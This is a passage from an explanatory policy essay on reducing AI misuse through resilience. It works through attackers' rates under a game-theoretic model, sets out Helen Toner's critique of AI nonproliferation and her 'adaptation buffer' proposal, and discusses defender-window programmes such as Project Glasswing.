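Governments can still control some of the other things an attacker needs. A toxin designed with AI does no harm until someone makes it, and a supplier can screen orders for dangerous chemicals or DNA sequences without knowing which model the customer used.

### Making misuse less rewarding

Resilience means reducing the damage from misuse through measures such as patches, backups and stocks of medical supplies. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, resilience lowers an attacker's gain. Suppose that in the earlier worked example, better patches and backups cut every attacker's gain by a quarter, while the evidence and the penalties stay the same.

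| | Gains as before | Gains cut by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally aggressive: attack rate of each | 32% | 9% |
| A's gains doubled: A's attack rate | 63% | 48% |
| A's gains doubled: B's attack rate | 40% | 25% |

Both actors attack less in every row, although the defender is no better at identifying them. But A's aggression still encourages B, whose rate rises from 9 to 25 per cent instead of from 32 to 40. Resilience reduces attacks, but one attacker still provides cover for another. It does little against distillation, because a backup cannot undo the copying of a model's abilities.

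How far governments can rely on resilience is disputed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. By her account, they want to keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters and building safeguards into the models. The reasoning is that AI may soon make mass attacks much easier, that some people will certainly try them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions, so defences that usually work are not good enough.

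Toner accepts the danger but doubts that the controls could last. The most advanced models are increasingly expensive to build, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

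She proposes using the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for its misuse. During that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, plan for recovery after large attacks, screen DNA orders, and prepare vaccines and protective equipment. She offers this list as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The general approach does not depend on the details of her list, but its chance of success does, because each measure has to be ready before attackers get the capability.

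Project Glasswing is close to a practical trial of this idea. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and warned that such capabilities would soon spread. The selected organisations could start repairs before then. At first they had to keep their findings within the programme, but in May Anthropic allowed them to inform regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026). Finding flaws improves security only once someone writes and installs the patches. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes a brief "defender's window" and lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems to fix. Both companies sell AI tools to defenders, so they gain if governments accept this argument.

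The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests. She supports limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability, and she admits that the delay may be too short if AI advances very quickly. They mainly disagree about how long governments should try to keep control and how much surveillance they should accept to keep it. The answer may depend on the type of harm. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack on its records, but nobody can recall a virus after its release, and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. The case for strict limits is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks, even if those limits eventually fail.
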